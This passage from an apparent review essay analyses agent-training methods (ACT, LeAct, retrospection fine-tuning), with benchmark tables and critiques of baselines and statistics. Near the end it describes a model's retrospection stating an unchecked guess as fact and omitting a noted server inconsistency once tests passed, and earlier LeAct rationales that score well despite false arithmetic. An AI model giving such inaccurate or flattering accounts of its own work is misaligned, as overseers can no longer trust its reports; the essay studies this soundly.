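|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with reasoning | 50.00 | 39.30 | 15.53 | 18.68 |
| ACT alone | 62.14 | 59.45 | 21.53 | 30.04 |
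| Imitation | 85.71 | 79.85 | 28.00 | 21.94 |
| Early Experience (self-reflection) | 86.43 | 79.10 | 30.93 | 22.82 |
| SAND | 85.71 | 83.09 | 20.27 | 29.41 |
| Agent-R | 87.86 | 81.09 | 24.07 | 16.95 |
| ACT, then imitation | 89.76 | 83.58 | 32.00 | 32.85 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.28 | 90.80 | 39.53 | 30.52 |
| All three stages | 96.19 | 91.54 | 42.80 | 34.63 |

The second is for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model that starts much weaker on these tasks.

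| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with reasoning | 11.91 | 10.94 | 12.47 | 6.31 |
| ACT alone | 16.90 | 11.94 | 11.53 | 12.03 |
| Imitation | 62.62 | 56.97 | 12.87 | 8.10 |
| Early Experience (self-reflection) | 42.62 | 35.32 | 13.27 | 8.97 |
| SAND | 36.91 | 28.11 | 7.00 | 8.11 |
| Agent-R | 66.43 | 63.93 | 13.40 | 9.25 |
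| ACT, then imitation | 74.52 | 67.41 | 14.80 | 10.40 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 81.67 | 77.11 | 23.40 | 12.44 |
| All three stages | 87.14 | 83.83 | 24.13 | 21.67 |

Adding ACT before imitation raised all eight scores, as did adding it before reinforcement learning. The gains over imitation average 6.3 points for Qwen and 5.4 for Olmo across the three environments, excluding the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. ScienceWorld accounts for more than half of Qwen's average gain, and ALFWorld for about three-quarters of Olmo's.

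Some of the differences are tiny. On the 140 familiar ALFWorld tasks, self-reflection with Qwen beat imitation by one task. On the 134 unfamiliar ones, ACT followed by imitation beat SAND by less than one task, averaged over three runs. Those runs repeated the test but apparently not the training, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if someone retrained the models. Olmo's WebShop scores are even less reliable. The standard deviation for imitation was 9 points, but chance over 500 shopping tasks should account for only about 1.5, so something else must have differed between the runs.

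Liu and colleagues describe ACT alone as better than prompting but worse than imitation, because it trains a model to judge actions rather than produce them. In the tables, however, ACT alone beat imitation with both models on ScienceWorld, and adding imitation training after ACT lowered Olmo's score there from 12.03 to 10.40. On WebShop, Olmo scored slightly lower with ACT alone than with prompting, so any benefit there came from preparing the model for the later stages.

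Training on the household tasks also affected Qwen's general reasoning. Imitation lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from 51.52% to 44.61%, while ACT alone raised it to 53.37%. On MATH-500, ACT raised the score from 86.93% to 87.73%, a difference of four questions. These gains are small, and the more useful result is that ACT didn't lower either score. But the ACT model was tested before the imitation stage, and imitation is what lowered the GPQA-Diamond score in the comparison.

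Individual runs suggest how the agents differ. One imitation-trained agent bought a $55 shirt for a shopper who wanted to pay less than $50. Another tried to put a cloth in a cabinet and repeated the same failed command for more than 30 steps. An agent trained with all three stages failed twice to put a spoon on a dining table, then wrote that it was still at the sink and had to go to the table first. Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to the lack of failed states in the demonstrations. But ACT's pairs come from the same expert states, so they don't include failed states either. The agent that recovered had also been through reinforcement learning, and the two household tasks are different, so comparing these runs doesn't isolate ACT's effect.

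### Were the baselines fair?

Liu and colleagues got much weaker results from self-reflection than Zhang and colleagues, who found gains of several points on familiar ALFWorld tasks. Liu's team followed the main steps of the method, including running both actions and mixing the reflections with the ordinary demonstrations. Xiyao Wang is listed as an author of both papers, which makes a basic misunderstanding of the method less likely.

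Their version, however, seems to have used one alternative per state, which did worse than two or four in the original WebShop experiments. Their WebShop training set had 3,071 expert steps, only about a fifth of the original's size. These differences could shrink a gain, but they don't explain why Olmo lost 20 points on ALFWorld.

SAND's score with Olmo fell further, while Agent-R's rose. The two methods whose scores fell train the agent to write a comparison before it acts, while Agent-R mostly trains on sequences of actions with an occasional reflection. Perhaps Olmo was too weak to write useful comparisons from the current state alone, or perhaps writing them confused it. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. Self-reflection did better with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, raising its ALFWorld rate from 85.00% to 88.57%. ACT followed by imitation reached the same rate, but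 ACT did better on unfamiliar tasks, with 91.04% to self-reflection's 88.06%. ACT trained Qwen3-4B using alternatives sampled from Qwen3-8B, so its pairs don't have to come from the model being trained.

Liu and colleagues' version of SAND is harder to judge. They sampled five actions and based the critiques on running them, but their description doesn't mention following each action to the end of the task or repeating the process. Xia and colleagues found that two different models gained about 14 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks after a single round, so the lack of repetition alone can't explain why Qwen3-8B gained nothing. The lack of final scores for the sampled actions might explain it.

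An experiment in the original SAND paper supports that suspicion. Xia and colleagues kept the sampled alternatives but skipped the critiques, so the model compared the actions without knowing how they had turned out. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 85.7% to 70.6%, slightly below the 72.1% it reached with imitation. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 92.9% to 85.0%, which still beat imitation at 79.3%. This is better evidence for grounding than the comparison between self-reflection and STaR-style rationales, because both versions of SAND name alternatives sampled from the agent. The test is still imperfect, since skipping the critiques also removes a round of written analysis.

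Liu and colleagues changed Agent-R the most. They ran the current agent, treated its first departure from the expert's path as its first error, then appended a reflection and the expert's remaining steps. This skips both the tree search and the agent's judgement of its own mistakes. An agent that picks up book 1 where the expert took book 3 has left the path without making an error, but the reflection would still correct it. Yuan and colleagues meant the agent to learn from errors it could already recognise, so the result is weak evidence about their original method.

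The methods that Liu and colleagues compare differ in their data as well as their training objective. They argue that rewarding a judgement works better than copying a rationale, since they say all the methods used the same expert and alternative actions. That can be true of self-reflection, but SAND had five sampled candidates and Agent-R had whole attempts by the agent.

### Controls with the same pairs

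For a cleaner comparison, Liu and colleagues ran three controls on Qwen3-8B that kept ACT's pairs and changed only how the first stage used them. Each was followed by the same imitation and reinforcement learning. The first control fine-tuned the model to output the expert action from each pair, with no rationale. The second used DPO. The third kept ACT's reinforcement learning and reward but had the model choose without reasoning first, so comparing it with ACT isolates the effect of the written reasoning.

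Liu and colleagues also trained the baselines for longer to match ACT, since an added stage might help simply by adding training. They conclude that neither the pairs nor the extra training accounts for the gains by itself. This conclusion is about the overall pattern, since the full method doesn't lead in every setting.

Che and colleagues randomised the reward with coin flips, but neither set of controls does this. Most of the improvement in their experiment seems to come from practice at reasoning about actions, which ACT also provides. Rewarding a randomly chosen action from each pair would show how much of ACT's gain depends on knowing which action was the expert's.

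### Inserting a misleading rationale

Liu and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affects the choice, using 400 ALFWorld pairs that the model hadn't trained on. They ran both the original Qwen3-8B and the model trained with ACT alone under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned freely. In the second, it had to choose immediately. In the third, they inserted a plausible rationale for the wrong action as though the model had just written it, and let the model complete only the choice.

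| Condition | Original model | After ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, chose the expert action | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| No rationale, chose the expert action | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Misleading rationale, chose the expert action | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Misleading rationale, chose the action it favoured | 81.75 | 28.25 |

The original model did slightly worse than chance. This is understandable because ACT's alternatives are actions that the same model proposed, so it was often choosing between the expert's action and its own.

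After ACT, the model chose correctly on 80.75% of pairs without writing anything. Reasoning raised accuracy by 5.75 points, or 23 pairs out of 400. The model can therefore use most of what it learned about these choices without a written rationale. The rationale still affects the choice, since accuracy was 30 points lower with a misleading rationale than with none.

The third row may mean that ACT improved the model's judgement. On this reading, the trained model has learned that the agent must go to the sink before it can wash a spoon there, so it doesn't follow a rationale that contradicts this. The original model has not learned this as firmly, so it follows the rationale that appears to be its own output. The row could also mean that ACT made the model's choice depend less on the rationale, whatever it contains. In that case, the model would also be less influenced by a sound rationale.

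A rough calculation supports the second reading. It assumes that every wrong choice made without a rationale went to the alternative action. On that assumption, the misleading rationale cut the original model's odds of choosing the expert action from 0.86 (46.25 to 53.75) to 0.028 (2.25 to 81.75), a factor of about 31. It cut the trained model's odds from 4.2 to 1.8, a factor of 2.3. If training had improved only the model's judgement and left its sensitivity to the text unchanged, its odds would have fallen to 0.13, and it would have chosen the expert action about 12% of the time. It actually chose the expert action in 64% of the answers that named one of the two actions.

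This calculation treats all the pairs alike, which may be wrong. A model that is almost certain about most pairs and unsure about the rest could have the same average odds, and a 31-fold shift in the odds wouldn't reverse the choices it is almost certain about. Reinforcement learning often makes models more certain, so better judgement could still explain the result. ACT may also have changed how the model writes, so the inserted text might have been unfamiliar to it and influenced it less.

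Inserting sound rationales would help settle the question. The researchers could take pairs that the trained model gets wrong or is unsure about without a rationale, and give it a good argument for the expert action. A model with better judgement should often accept the argument, while one that has stopped relying on the text would choose as before. Liu and colleagues inserted only misleading rationales, and only into the model that had finished the first stage. The agents with the best scores later went through imitation learning on bare actions, and most also went through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how far those agents' actions depend on what they write.

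## LeAct: keeping only rationales that help recover the expert action

In ACT, the reward affects a rationale only through the choice that follows it. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores the rationale itself by how much it helps a model predict the expert's action. Most of the experts are programs that give no reasons, such as poker solvers, so the language model writes the rationales, and the score determines which ones become training text.

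### An expert with no reasons to give

Most of the experiments use Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker. Each player receives one private card and bets, then a public card appears and they bet again. A private card that matches the public card's rank wins; otherwise the higher private card wins. Opponents can easily guess the cards of a player who always bets strong hands and folds weak ones, so good play is partly random. The expert action is therefore a set of probabilities, such as folding 62% of the time, calling 38% and never raising.

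These probabilities come from counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that goes through the game many times and shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. Its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The result is a table with a row of action probabilities for every state. A state is everything a player can see when choosing an action: the private card, any public card and the betting so far.

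The solver's probabilities never depend on the opponent's hidden card, so a player who sees only the state could in principle work out everything the solver's strategy depends on. LeAct therefore avoids the problem of an expert who acts on information the player can't see.

### Writing, scoring and training

Suppose a player holds the seven of hearts, the public card is the three of diamonds, and the opponent has bet after the player checked. Qwen3-8B, the model in training, receives this state with a vague summary of the solver's strategy ("Fold: often; Call: sometimes; Raise: never") and explains why the strategy makes sense. It writes eight candidate rationales. The same model then predicts the action from the state and each candidate, without the summary. With x for the state, y for the expert action and z for the rationale, the score is

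Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

A rationale that raises the probability of the expert action from 0.2 to 0.5 scores ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 ≈ 0.92, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 scores about −0.69. Because the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 scores about 2.30, even though the model would still almost never choose the action.

Yang and colleagues discard candidates without positive scores and keep at most the best two for each state. They then fine-tune the model on two tasks. In the first, it sees only the state and learns to write the rationale followed by the solver's exact probabilities. In the second, it sees the state and the summary and learns to write the rationale, which should make it better at writing rationales in the next round. They run this process for up to three rounds.

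The second term of the score comes from four rationales that the model writes without the summary. A candidate therefore has to help recover the expert action more than the model's own reasoning does, which gets harder as the model improves. *RLP* (2025) uses a similar log-ratio to reward thoughts during pretraining, but compares the prediction after a thought with a prediction made without one.

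For a mixed strategy, the score is an average weighted by the solver's probabilities. Yang and colleagues give an example for the seven of hearts in an early draft. Without the rationale, the model predicts folding, calling and raising with probabilities of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34. With the rationale, the probabilities are 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02. The score should be 0.62 × ln(0.58/0.33) + 0.38 × ln(0.40/0.33), or about 0.42, but the draft gives 0.84. The later version omits the figure.

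The program takes these probabilities from a line the model writes, such as "Fold: 0.58, Call: 0.40, Raise: 0.02", rather than from inside the model, so they may differ from what the model would actually do. Yang and colleagues compared the resulting scores with scores computed from token probabilities. They report that the two methods agreed on the best rationale in 89% to 98% of states. However, these percentages only measure how often the rationale ranked highest by the token method also had a positive score under the written method, in states with at least one positive candidate. The 98% comes from only 74 states, and the overall rank correlation was about 0.65.

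### The rationale as a hidden variable

The score comes from a statistical argument that treats the rationale as a hidden variable, something that connects the state to the action but appears in no record. A model that reasons before it acts gives the expert action the probability

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every rationale the model might write. Training should raise this probability, but nobody can add up all possible texts. Sampling rationales from the model unaided would waste most of the effort in states where it seldom finds the expert action. Yang and colleagues therefore sample from q(z | x, y), the model with the expert action in view. To correct for the different source, each sample needs an importance weight:

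w = p(z, y | x) / q(z | x, y) = e^Δ × ρ × p(y | x), with ρ = p(z | x) / q(z | x, y)

The factor p(y | x) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their relative weights. The factor ρ compares the model's probability of writing the rationale from the state alone with its probability of writing it when it also knows the action. ρ is small for rationales that the model would write only after seeing the action, so it corrects for the mismatch behind most criticism of STaR's hints.

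LeAct drops ρ and ranks candidates by Δ alone, which can change their order. Suppose the model gives the expert action a probability of 0.2. One rationale argues from the opponent's bet and raises this to 0.5, so e^Δ is 2.5. The model is half as likely to write it unaided, so ρ is 0.5 and the full weight, ρe^Δ, is 1.25. Another rationale reads "the strategy description recommends folding". It raises the probability to 1, so e^Δ is 5, but the model would hardly ever write it unaided. If ρ is 0.01, its full weight is 0.05. The argument from the bet has 25 times the full weight of the empty rationale but half its e^Δ, so LeAct ranks it lower.

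Yang and colleagues say that ρ is difficult to compute. They argue that leaving it out is safe if it varies little between candidates, or at least doesn't change their ranking. As evidence, they cite the agreement between the two ways of computing Δ and a comparison with random selection, but neither measures ρ. But an open model can calculate the likelihoods of a given text under both prompts, so the harder problem is probably that their ratio varies so much over hundreds of tokens that one candidate would get nearly all the weight.

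*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), an earlier study that also treats rationales as hidden variables, gives some reason for caution. It found that bias in related methods caused serious problems. Those methods include the wake-sleep family, from which LeAct takes its second training task. In one of LeAct's own Leduc tests, leaving out that task improved the results.

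### Scoring well by naming the action

An informative rationale makes the expert action easier to predict without merely naming it. The score measures only how much easier the action becomes to predict, so a rationale like "Fold most of the time" may score as high as a good argument for folding.

The main safeguard against rationales that repeat the solver's exact numbers is to give the model a vague summary instead. The prompt also includes an instruction not to write any exact numbers. But the model learns those numbers in training, so leaving them out of the prompt doesn't keep them out of the rationales. In one variant of LeAct, which trained the model on its own predictions instead of the solver's, 93.6% of the rationales repeated the solver's probabilities. This variant performed badly.

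Yang and colleagues also tested whether such quotations explain high scores. In two Leduc games, they compared candidates that contained at least one of the solver's probabilities, to three decimal places, with those that didn't. Candidates with quoted numbers made up 21% of one pool and 15% of the other, and their positive scores were lower on average. In the early draft's chart, the average positive score is about 0.4 with quoted numbers and 0.8 without in one game, and about 0.8 and 1.0 in the other.

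This is good evidence that rationales don't get high scores mainly by copying exact numbers, but they could still do so by naming the action in words. The published example of a good rationale ends with the advice to "lean toward folding, mix in calls, and rarely raise", which nearly paraphrases the summary. The averages also come from different states. If the model quotes numbers mostly in states where it has already memorised them, its own reasoning also does well there, leaving less room for improvement.

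A stricter test would remove the words that name the action and score the rest. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution when measuring how much one model's reasoning helps another. It uses a detector to find where the reasoning reveals the answer, and excludes any result for which the second model had already read that part.

Lee and colleagues took mathematical reasoning chains that stated a known answer early and deleted only the line where the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. A model trained on the edited chains scored 88.8% on MATH-500, compared with 64.2% for one trained on the originals.

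### Results in games

Yang and colleagues compare LeAct with two other methods. Plain imitation trains the model to output the solver's probabilities with no rationale. In expert iteration, the model writes eight rationales with predictions, without seeing the expert action, and trains on the two whose predictions are closest to the solver's. The model's own predicted probabilities are normally kept as the training target.

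The table shows exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win on average beyond the equilibrium result. A score of zero means perfect play. For the three-player game, it shows a related measure, the total of what each player could gain by changing strategy.

| Game | States | Starting model | Plain imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small | 4,032 | 1.351 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
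| Leduc, medium | 47,040 | 1.670 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large | 79,872 | 0.687 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.818 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Leduc, three players | 13,878 | 1.482 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Plain imitation was best in the smallest game, and its difference from LeAct in the medium game was within the noise. The test covers every state, so a model can do well by memorising the solver's table. Yang and colleagues suggest that the large game's table is too big for the model to memorise. But imitation also failed in the three-player game, which has fewer than a third as many states as the medium game. Imitation may have had too little training there, since it had one example per state while LeAct had up to four (two rationales, each used for both training tasks).

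Memorisation can't explain the results on new cards. In another version of the medium game, the model trained on five of the ten card ranks and played with the other five. LeAct's exploitability was 0.716, compared with 2.071 for expert iteration and 2.110 for plain imitation, as one would expect if its rationales taught something general about comparing hands. But 0.716 is still about twenty times worse than LeAct's result on states it had trained on.

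Flop Hold'em is a larger poker game with about a billion states, too many for an exact solver. The expert is instead a neural network trained by a related method, and its strategy is only approximately right. Yang and colleagues tested the models on 20,000 states that weren't in the training data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's probabilities were from the expert's. LeAct's average divergence was 0.0019, compared with 0.0053 for expert iteration, 0.0145 for plain imitation and 0.0321 for the starting model.

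LeAct also won head-to-head matches of 50,000 hands. It beat plain imitation by 60 ± 13 mbb per game (an mbb is a thousandth of the larger forced bet) and expert iteration by 62 ± 28. The second result is less secure because the paper calls the ± values standard errors in one place but describes 95% intervals in another. Plain imitation beat expert iteration by 41 ± 31, even though expert iteration was closer to the expert on average, so average divergence is an imperfect guide to which model wins money. None of the models played against the expert.

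### Results with a simulated robot

Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* introduces BuilderBench, in which an agent controls a robot to build a target structure from blocks. LeAct learns from the successful attempts of three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which serve as the experts.

On 20 tasks that none of the three expert models had solved, the LeAct model placed 57.8% of the cubes correctly, compared with 39.8% for plain imitation, 43.6% for expert iteration and 49.2% for the expert models' best attempts. The model that LeAct and expert iteration both started from had already reached 48.2%, so LeAct's own training added about ten percentage points, while expert iteration lowered the score.

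On the 26 tasks that at least one expert had solved, LeAct averaged 0.353 on a single attempt, below both the starting model (0.545) and expert iteration (0.502). When each model could keep its best of 64 attempts, LeAct scored highest, with 0.885 compared with 0.823 for the starting model and 0.701 for expert iteration. It had become more varied but less reliable. Oddly, the paper reports a higher LeAct average, 0.578, on tasks that no expert could solve. That figure may be a best-of-several score, although the paper defines it as an average.

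The score is cruder for the robot because the experts provide a single action instead of probabilities. The model predicts an action with the rationale and without it, and the score is the difference in how well the two predictions match the expert's action. A prediction gets 0.1 if the type of action is right. If the cube is also right, it gets 1 minus the distance between the predicted position and the expert's, or 1 if they are within a centimetre of each other. The coordinates appear to be in metres, so a prediction that is 10 centimetres off still gets 0.9.

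LeAct also shows the model the expert's exact action, not a vague summary of it, when the model writes its rationale. Yang and colleagues reason that the model can't recite coordinates from memory because they rarely repeat. But it can still copy them from the prompt. Their sample rationale gives the target coordinates, the gripper angle and the command to use. The target coordinates were already in the state, but a rationale like this comes close to specifying the action.

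### Which part of the method matters?

To test the selection step, Yang and colleagues trained two models on rationales from the same set of candidates for the medium Leduc game. For each state, the first model was trained on the highest-scoring rationale and the second on a random one. The first model was less exploitable, so the choice of rationale matters. This doesn't show that the score picks out good reasons, since a rationale that merely named the action would also beat a random one.

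The score Δ alone can't explain LeAct's lead over expert iteration. Within a state, p(y | x) is the same for all eight candidates, so ranking by Δ amounts to ranking by how close the resulting prediction is to the solver's, which expert iteration already does. Unlike expert iteration, LeAct also shows the writer a summary of the answer, rejects candidates that don't beat the model's own reasoning, trains on the solver's probabilities and adds the second training task.

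A two-by-two experiment separates the effect of the training target from the other differences between the methods. Each method was run once with the solver's probabilities as the target and once with the model's own. The table shows exploitability in the medium Leduc game, where the starting model scored 1.670.

| Method | Solver's probabilities | Model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | 1.028 | 0.443 |
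| LeAct | 0.157 | 1.057 |

LeAct's scored rationales helped only in combination with the solver's numbers. Changing only LeAct's target made its result nearly seven times worse, and with the model's own probabilities it lost clearly to expert iteration. The table therefore doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the rationales, and not the target, explain the gap between the two methods in their intended forms (0.157 against 0.443).

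The Flop Hold'em result is harder to interpret because the paper describes expert iteration inconsistently. In the main description, expert iteration trains on the model's own probabilities, but in the appendix on the head-to-head matches, it trains on the expert's. If the appendix is right, LeAct may have played against the weaker form of expert iteration.

In BuilderBench, the effect of how rationales were produced was easier to separate from the effect of whose actions were used. Of the 46 tasks, LeAct solved 21 at least once in 64 attempts with the expert's actions and 14 with the model's own. Expert iteration solved 10 with the expert's actions and 2 with the model's own, and the starting model solved 15. Producing rationales with LeAct instead of expert iteration therefore added 11 or 12 solved tasks, and using the expert's actions instead of the model's own added 7 or 8.

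These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that training on rationales written to reach a known answer made the same model, Qwen3-8B, worse. Even using them only for problems the model had failed, as STaR does, lowered its score by 4.0 points. LeAct's rationales may have helped for the same reason STaR's did, which is that the model had a lot to learn and was choosing from a short list of options. LeAct also discards rationales that don't help a reader who can't see the answer, which a correctness filter doesn't do.

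### Help from larger models, and other limits

LeAct is meant to replace reasoning written by people or stronger models, but its training starts with such reasoning. Qwen3-8B couldn't write useful rationales for these games at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples from models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. For the medium Leduc game they used 2,800 examples, half of them for writing rationales from the summary. For Liar's Dice and three-player Leduc, the examples covered every state. Expert iteration started from the same examples, so its comparison with LeAct is fair in this respect. But nobody has shown that LeAct can learn to reason from an expert's actions alone.

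LeAct also used more compute than expert iteration. Yang and colleagues estimate that a round of LeAct took about 38 GPU-hours in the medium Leduc game, compared with 12 for expert iteration, and about 64 compared with 30 in Flop Hold'em, though they describe the training compute as essentially the same. Some of LeAct's advantage could come from the extra training.

All experiments use one 8-billion-parameter model, and each main result comes from a single training run, reported at its best round. The error bars cover repeated tests of the same trained model. LeAct scored 0.037 on medium Leduc in the main results and 0.157 in the two-by-two experiment, which suggests separate runs can differ considerably.

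### Useful without being true

The rationale that scored 0.84 in the early draft includes a false estimate, based on the ranks and suits in the deck, that roughly 60% of opposing hands beat the seven of hearts. The deck has 40 cards and two are visible, which leaves 38. Sixteen of those are higher than a seven and three more would pair the public three, so the correct share is 19 out of 38, or 50%.

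The conclusion doesn't follow from the rationale's own figures either. It puts the player's chance of winning at 40% and the chance needed for a profitable call at 33%. These figures favour calling, but the rationale recommends folding most of the time. The score doesn't penalise this because the recommendation is close to the solver's strategy. A rationale that drew the right conclusion from the same figures would recommend calling and probably score lower.

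A Liar's Dice example that Yang and colleagues present as genuine probabilistic reasoning has a similar fault. Each player has one die, and the opponent bids that at least two dice show a four. The player has rolled a three, so the bid must be false. The LeAct model gives the bid a one-in-six chance of being true, then uses that uncertainty to justify sometimes bidding higher instead of challenging. Its final probabilities are still within two percentage points of the solver's.

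Even a true rationale wouldn't be the expert's own reason, because the expert here is a solver, which has only its calculations and the resulting table. Some of its choices don't have the kind of reason a rationale tries to give. When an equilibrium strategy mixes folding and calling, both have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would always take the better one. The particular mix stops the opponent from gaining by adapting to it. In Lipton's terms, the strength of the player's hand doesn't explain why the player folds rather than calls, although it may explain why the player folds rather than raises.

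LeAct provides better evidence that rationales influence the model's predictions than methods that check only the final answer, because each rationale it keeps improved the model's prediction when the model read it. But the model then trains on the solver's probabilities for the same states, and it may learn to produce them regardless of the rationale it writes first. Yang and colleagues didn't insert misleading rationales into the finished model, as Liu and colleagues did with ACT, so we don't know how much the rationales still influence predictions after training.

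## Self-retrospection: explaining one's own attempts without an expert

Early experience, ACT and LeAct all need an expert action at every state they train on. An agent without an expert can still try to explain why its own finished attempts went well or badly. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent do this between tries at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt included up to three of these reflections. Over 12 rounds on ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than an agent that started again without reflecting. In a question-answering test, adding a reflection worked 8 points better than only keeping the previous attempt in the prompt. But the model's weights never change, and a reflection that the mug isn't in any of the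 cabinets helps only in that kitchen.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained a student model on explanations, but a stronger model wrote them. GPT-4o read a question x and a possibly wrong answer y, then wrote a critique c. The student learned to maximise log P(c | x, y), but in the tests it just answered questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 37.8% before it and 50.4% after training on GPT-4o's own answers. Both kinds of training text came from GPT-4o, so access to a stronger model can't explain the whole gain. On five benchmarks the student roughly matched a model trained by reinforcement learning (50.2% against 50.9%), using 8 GPU-hours instead of 1,152. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques contain errors.

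### Training on the explanation alone

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also does without the teacher. In its method, retrospection-only fine-tuning (ROFT), a model attempts a task, explains the attempt, trains on the explanation and moves on to new tasks. Most of the experiments use Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, as an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects. The agent can search and edit files and run commands for up to 100 turns.

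After each attempt, the model receives the task, a shortened record of its thoughts, actions and their results, its final code change, and the results of the project's tests. The prompt is to write one short paragraph that names a decision that mattered, gives the evidence for or against it, corrects it if necessary, and describes when to apply the lesson. It includes a warning that individual decisions can be right or wrong whether or not the tests pass. The model writes four of these retrospections for each of 64 attempts and is then trained on them.

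With h for everything in the prompt, y for a retrospection and T for the total number of retrospection tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = − (1/T) Σ Σⱼ log π_θ(yⱼ | h, y up to j)

The sums cover every token of every retrospection, including the thinking before the final paragraph. The agent's actions are part of h, so the loss doesn't directly make any action more probable. Failed attempts count as much as successful ones, and nobody filters the explanations for quality. The agent doesn't see old retrospections in later tasks or write new ones before acting, so any benefit has to come through the weights that explaining and acting share.

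Putting the outcome in h also limits hindsight leakage, because the model learns to discuss results it has been shown. An agent trained with early experience may instead learn to state results it hasn't seen.

In one of the two published examples of this training text, a library crashed when a database column was called "session", because one of the library's functions had a parameter with the same name. The agent renamed the parameter in that function, but one test still failed, and the test's name pointed to a second function. In its thinking, the model guessed that the second function "likely also has" the parameter and noted that it needed to check. In the final paragraph, it stated the guess as a fact. The guess fits the failed test, but the model couldn't have checked it because the shortened record left out that function's code.

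In the other example, the attempt succeeded. A testing tool kept old requests after a test crashed, and the agent changed the tool so that it cleared its own list. During the attempt, the agent wrote that this left a separate mock server "in an inconsistent state". The tests passed, and in the retrospection the model wrote that the fix ensured a "proper state reset". It didn't mention the server, though it had just read the agent's remark in the record. The model seems to have accepted the fix because the tests passed, despite the warning in the prompt.

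### Gains over imitation and reinforcement learning

Light and colleagues trained on 767 tasks that the untrained model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, a choice that favours reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs that weren't in the training data.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2 |
| Reflect, retry and reinforce successful retries (ERL) | 45.6 |
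| Critiques written by a stronger model | 46.0 |
| Self-critiques with successful revisions (SCFT) | 46.8 |
| Imitating its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.0 |
| ROFT | 49.2 |

ROFT's lead over GRPO was six tasks, and chance could move either score by about two points. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the lead was fifteen tasks (58.8% against 55.8%). On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, GRPO solved 25.3%, while ROFT solved 26.8% according to the paper's abstract but 29.0% (212 of 731 tasks) according to the main text. The difference in training speed is clearer. ROFT reached 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 1.29 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0%.

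Training the model to imitate its own attempts, including the failures, produced more than half of ROFT's gain over no training. Some of ROFT's benefit may therefore come from any further training on the model's own text about such tasks. The baselines also don't include imitating only the successful first attempts, which would be the most natural comparison.

Longer training didn't help either. ROFT's average reward on the training tasks peaked at 0.563 near the 18th update and fell to 0.483 by the 40th. Light and colleagues suspect that the retrospections became repetitive as the same tasks were repeated. ROFT's score in the table comes from the 20th update and GRPO's from the 40th.

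ROFT can also train on tasks the model has never solved, where GRPO has no successes to reinforce. Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the model, each on one task that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, one copy succeeded on 1.75% of attempts and another on 3.29%. The 64 failures are weak evidence that the starting rate was zero, because a model that succeeds 1.75% of the time would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. The evidence of learning is stronger for a task that began with two successes in 64 attempts, where the success rate rose to 12%.

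### Does the content of the explanation matter?

ROFT still solved 246 of the 500 tasks when its retrospections used only the record and the final code change, without the test verdict. Light and colleagues suggest that the record already contains enough evidence, such as the results of tests the agent ran itself. The result could also mean that the accuracy of the diagnosis doesn't matter much. Che and colleagues found something similar with next-state prediction, where training on mismatched outcomes kept most of the gain.

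Other experiments suggest that the content of the retrospections does matter. In one, the model had to explain after each success how it could have solved the task more directly. Agents trained on those retrospections used 11.7% fewer tokens and 13.1% fewer turns, though the loss did not reward short attempts. They also solved slightly fewer training tasks in the same period (58.4% against 61.6%), but that difference may be due to chance.

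In a second experiment, Light and colleagues gave some parts of the retrospections double weight in a single update, then tested the model on 64 training tasks. Compared with equal weights, doubling the weight on the corrections raised the success rate by 3.8 points, on the evidence by 3.6 and on the general lessons by 3.1. The standard errors are all above 2 points, so the three gains are barely distinguishable from one another or from zero.

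In the third experiment, GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, judged which steps in 254 recorded attempts were right. After ten updates, ROFT had made 32.4% of the right steps more probable, but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. For GRPO the figures were 44.1% and 45.3%. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so it can't directly single out the bad steps in a successful attempt, as an explanation can. These results are the best evidence that the retrospections carry useful information about particular actions. The evidence would be stronger if Light and colleagues had also measured the model that copied its own attempts. They also didn't train a model on retrospections paired with attempts they weren't written about, which would directly test whether the diagnosis has to match the attempt.

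### A teacher that knows how the attempt went

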